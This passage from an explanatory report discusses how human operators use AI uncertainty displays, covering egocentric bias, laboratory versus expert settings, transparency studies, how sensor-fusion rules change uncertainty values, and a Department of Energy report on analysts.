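Users also have to weigh the sources against their own opinion. According to University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, a study of decisions with several advisers identified egocentric bias as one of two main reasons people use advice poorly. This bias could make any display of u less effective, since an overconfident operator will overrule sensors that have much more evidence.

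### From online participants to trained operators

Most of these participants had little training and little at stake. In the house-price experiments, the top 10% of participants earned a $1.30 bonus. A factory operator might see the same screen every day for years and find out what happened after each warning, so u could be far more useful to them than to someone pricing 16 apartments.

However, practice alone may not be enough. The students in the vehicle experiment made 200 decisions, with feedback after each one, and confidence labels still did not make them more accurate. There is better evidence from experts for transparency than for stated uncertainty. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of experts in realistic tasks, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation. These studies generally support showing how a system reached its advice.

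Trained operators may also have information that the machine lacks. In the 2023 experiments, people and the AI had identical information, so people had little chance to improve on its predictions. An operator who can hear a bearing grinding has a better reason to overrule a doubtful output than those participants had. The laboratory results could therefore understate the benefit of showing u to such an operator, but also the harm if the operator is overconfident.

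Findings from simulated advice about how people react to the words "very high uncertainty" may well carry over to a real system, because users can't see how the software produced the words. But whether the reaction improves decisions depends on whether the words are accurate. Holstein and colleagues set the two kinds of uncertainty independently of each other, whereas a real model given an unfamiliar case may also misjudge how random the outcome is.

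Fusion makes this harder for users to learn. With one adviser, a user can learn over time how often "somewhat confident" advice is wrong. A fused u also depends on which rule the engineer chose and how many sources were connected. Switching from averaging to cumulative fusion would lower the bearing's u from 0.327 to 0.140 with the same readings, so an experienced operator's sense of what counts as a high value would no longer apply.

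In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) write that it remains unclear how professional analysts use uncertainty information from AI models. They cite a comparison in which intelligence analysts interpreted both verbal and visual expressions of probability inconsistently. They planned to interview analysts about model outputs that state uncertainty, but had not begun the study when they published the report in July 2025. The interviews could show how analysts interpret these displays, but measuring the effect on their decisions would take an experiment.
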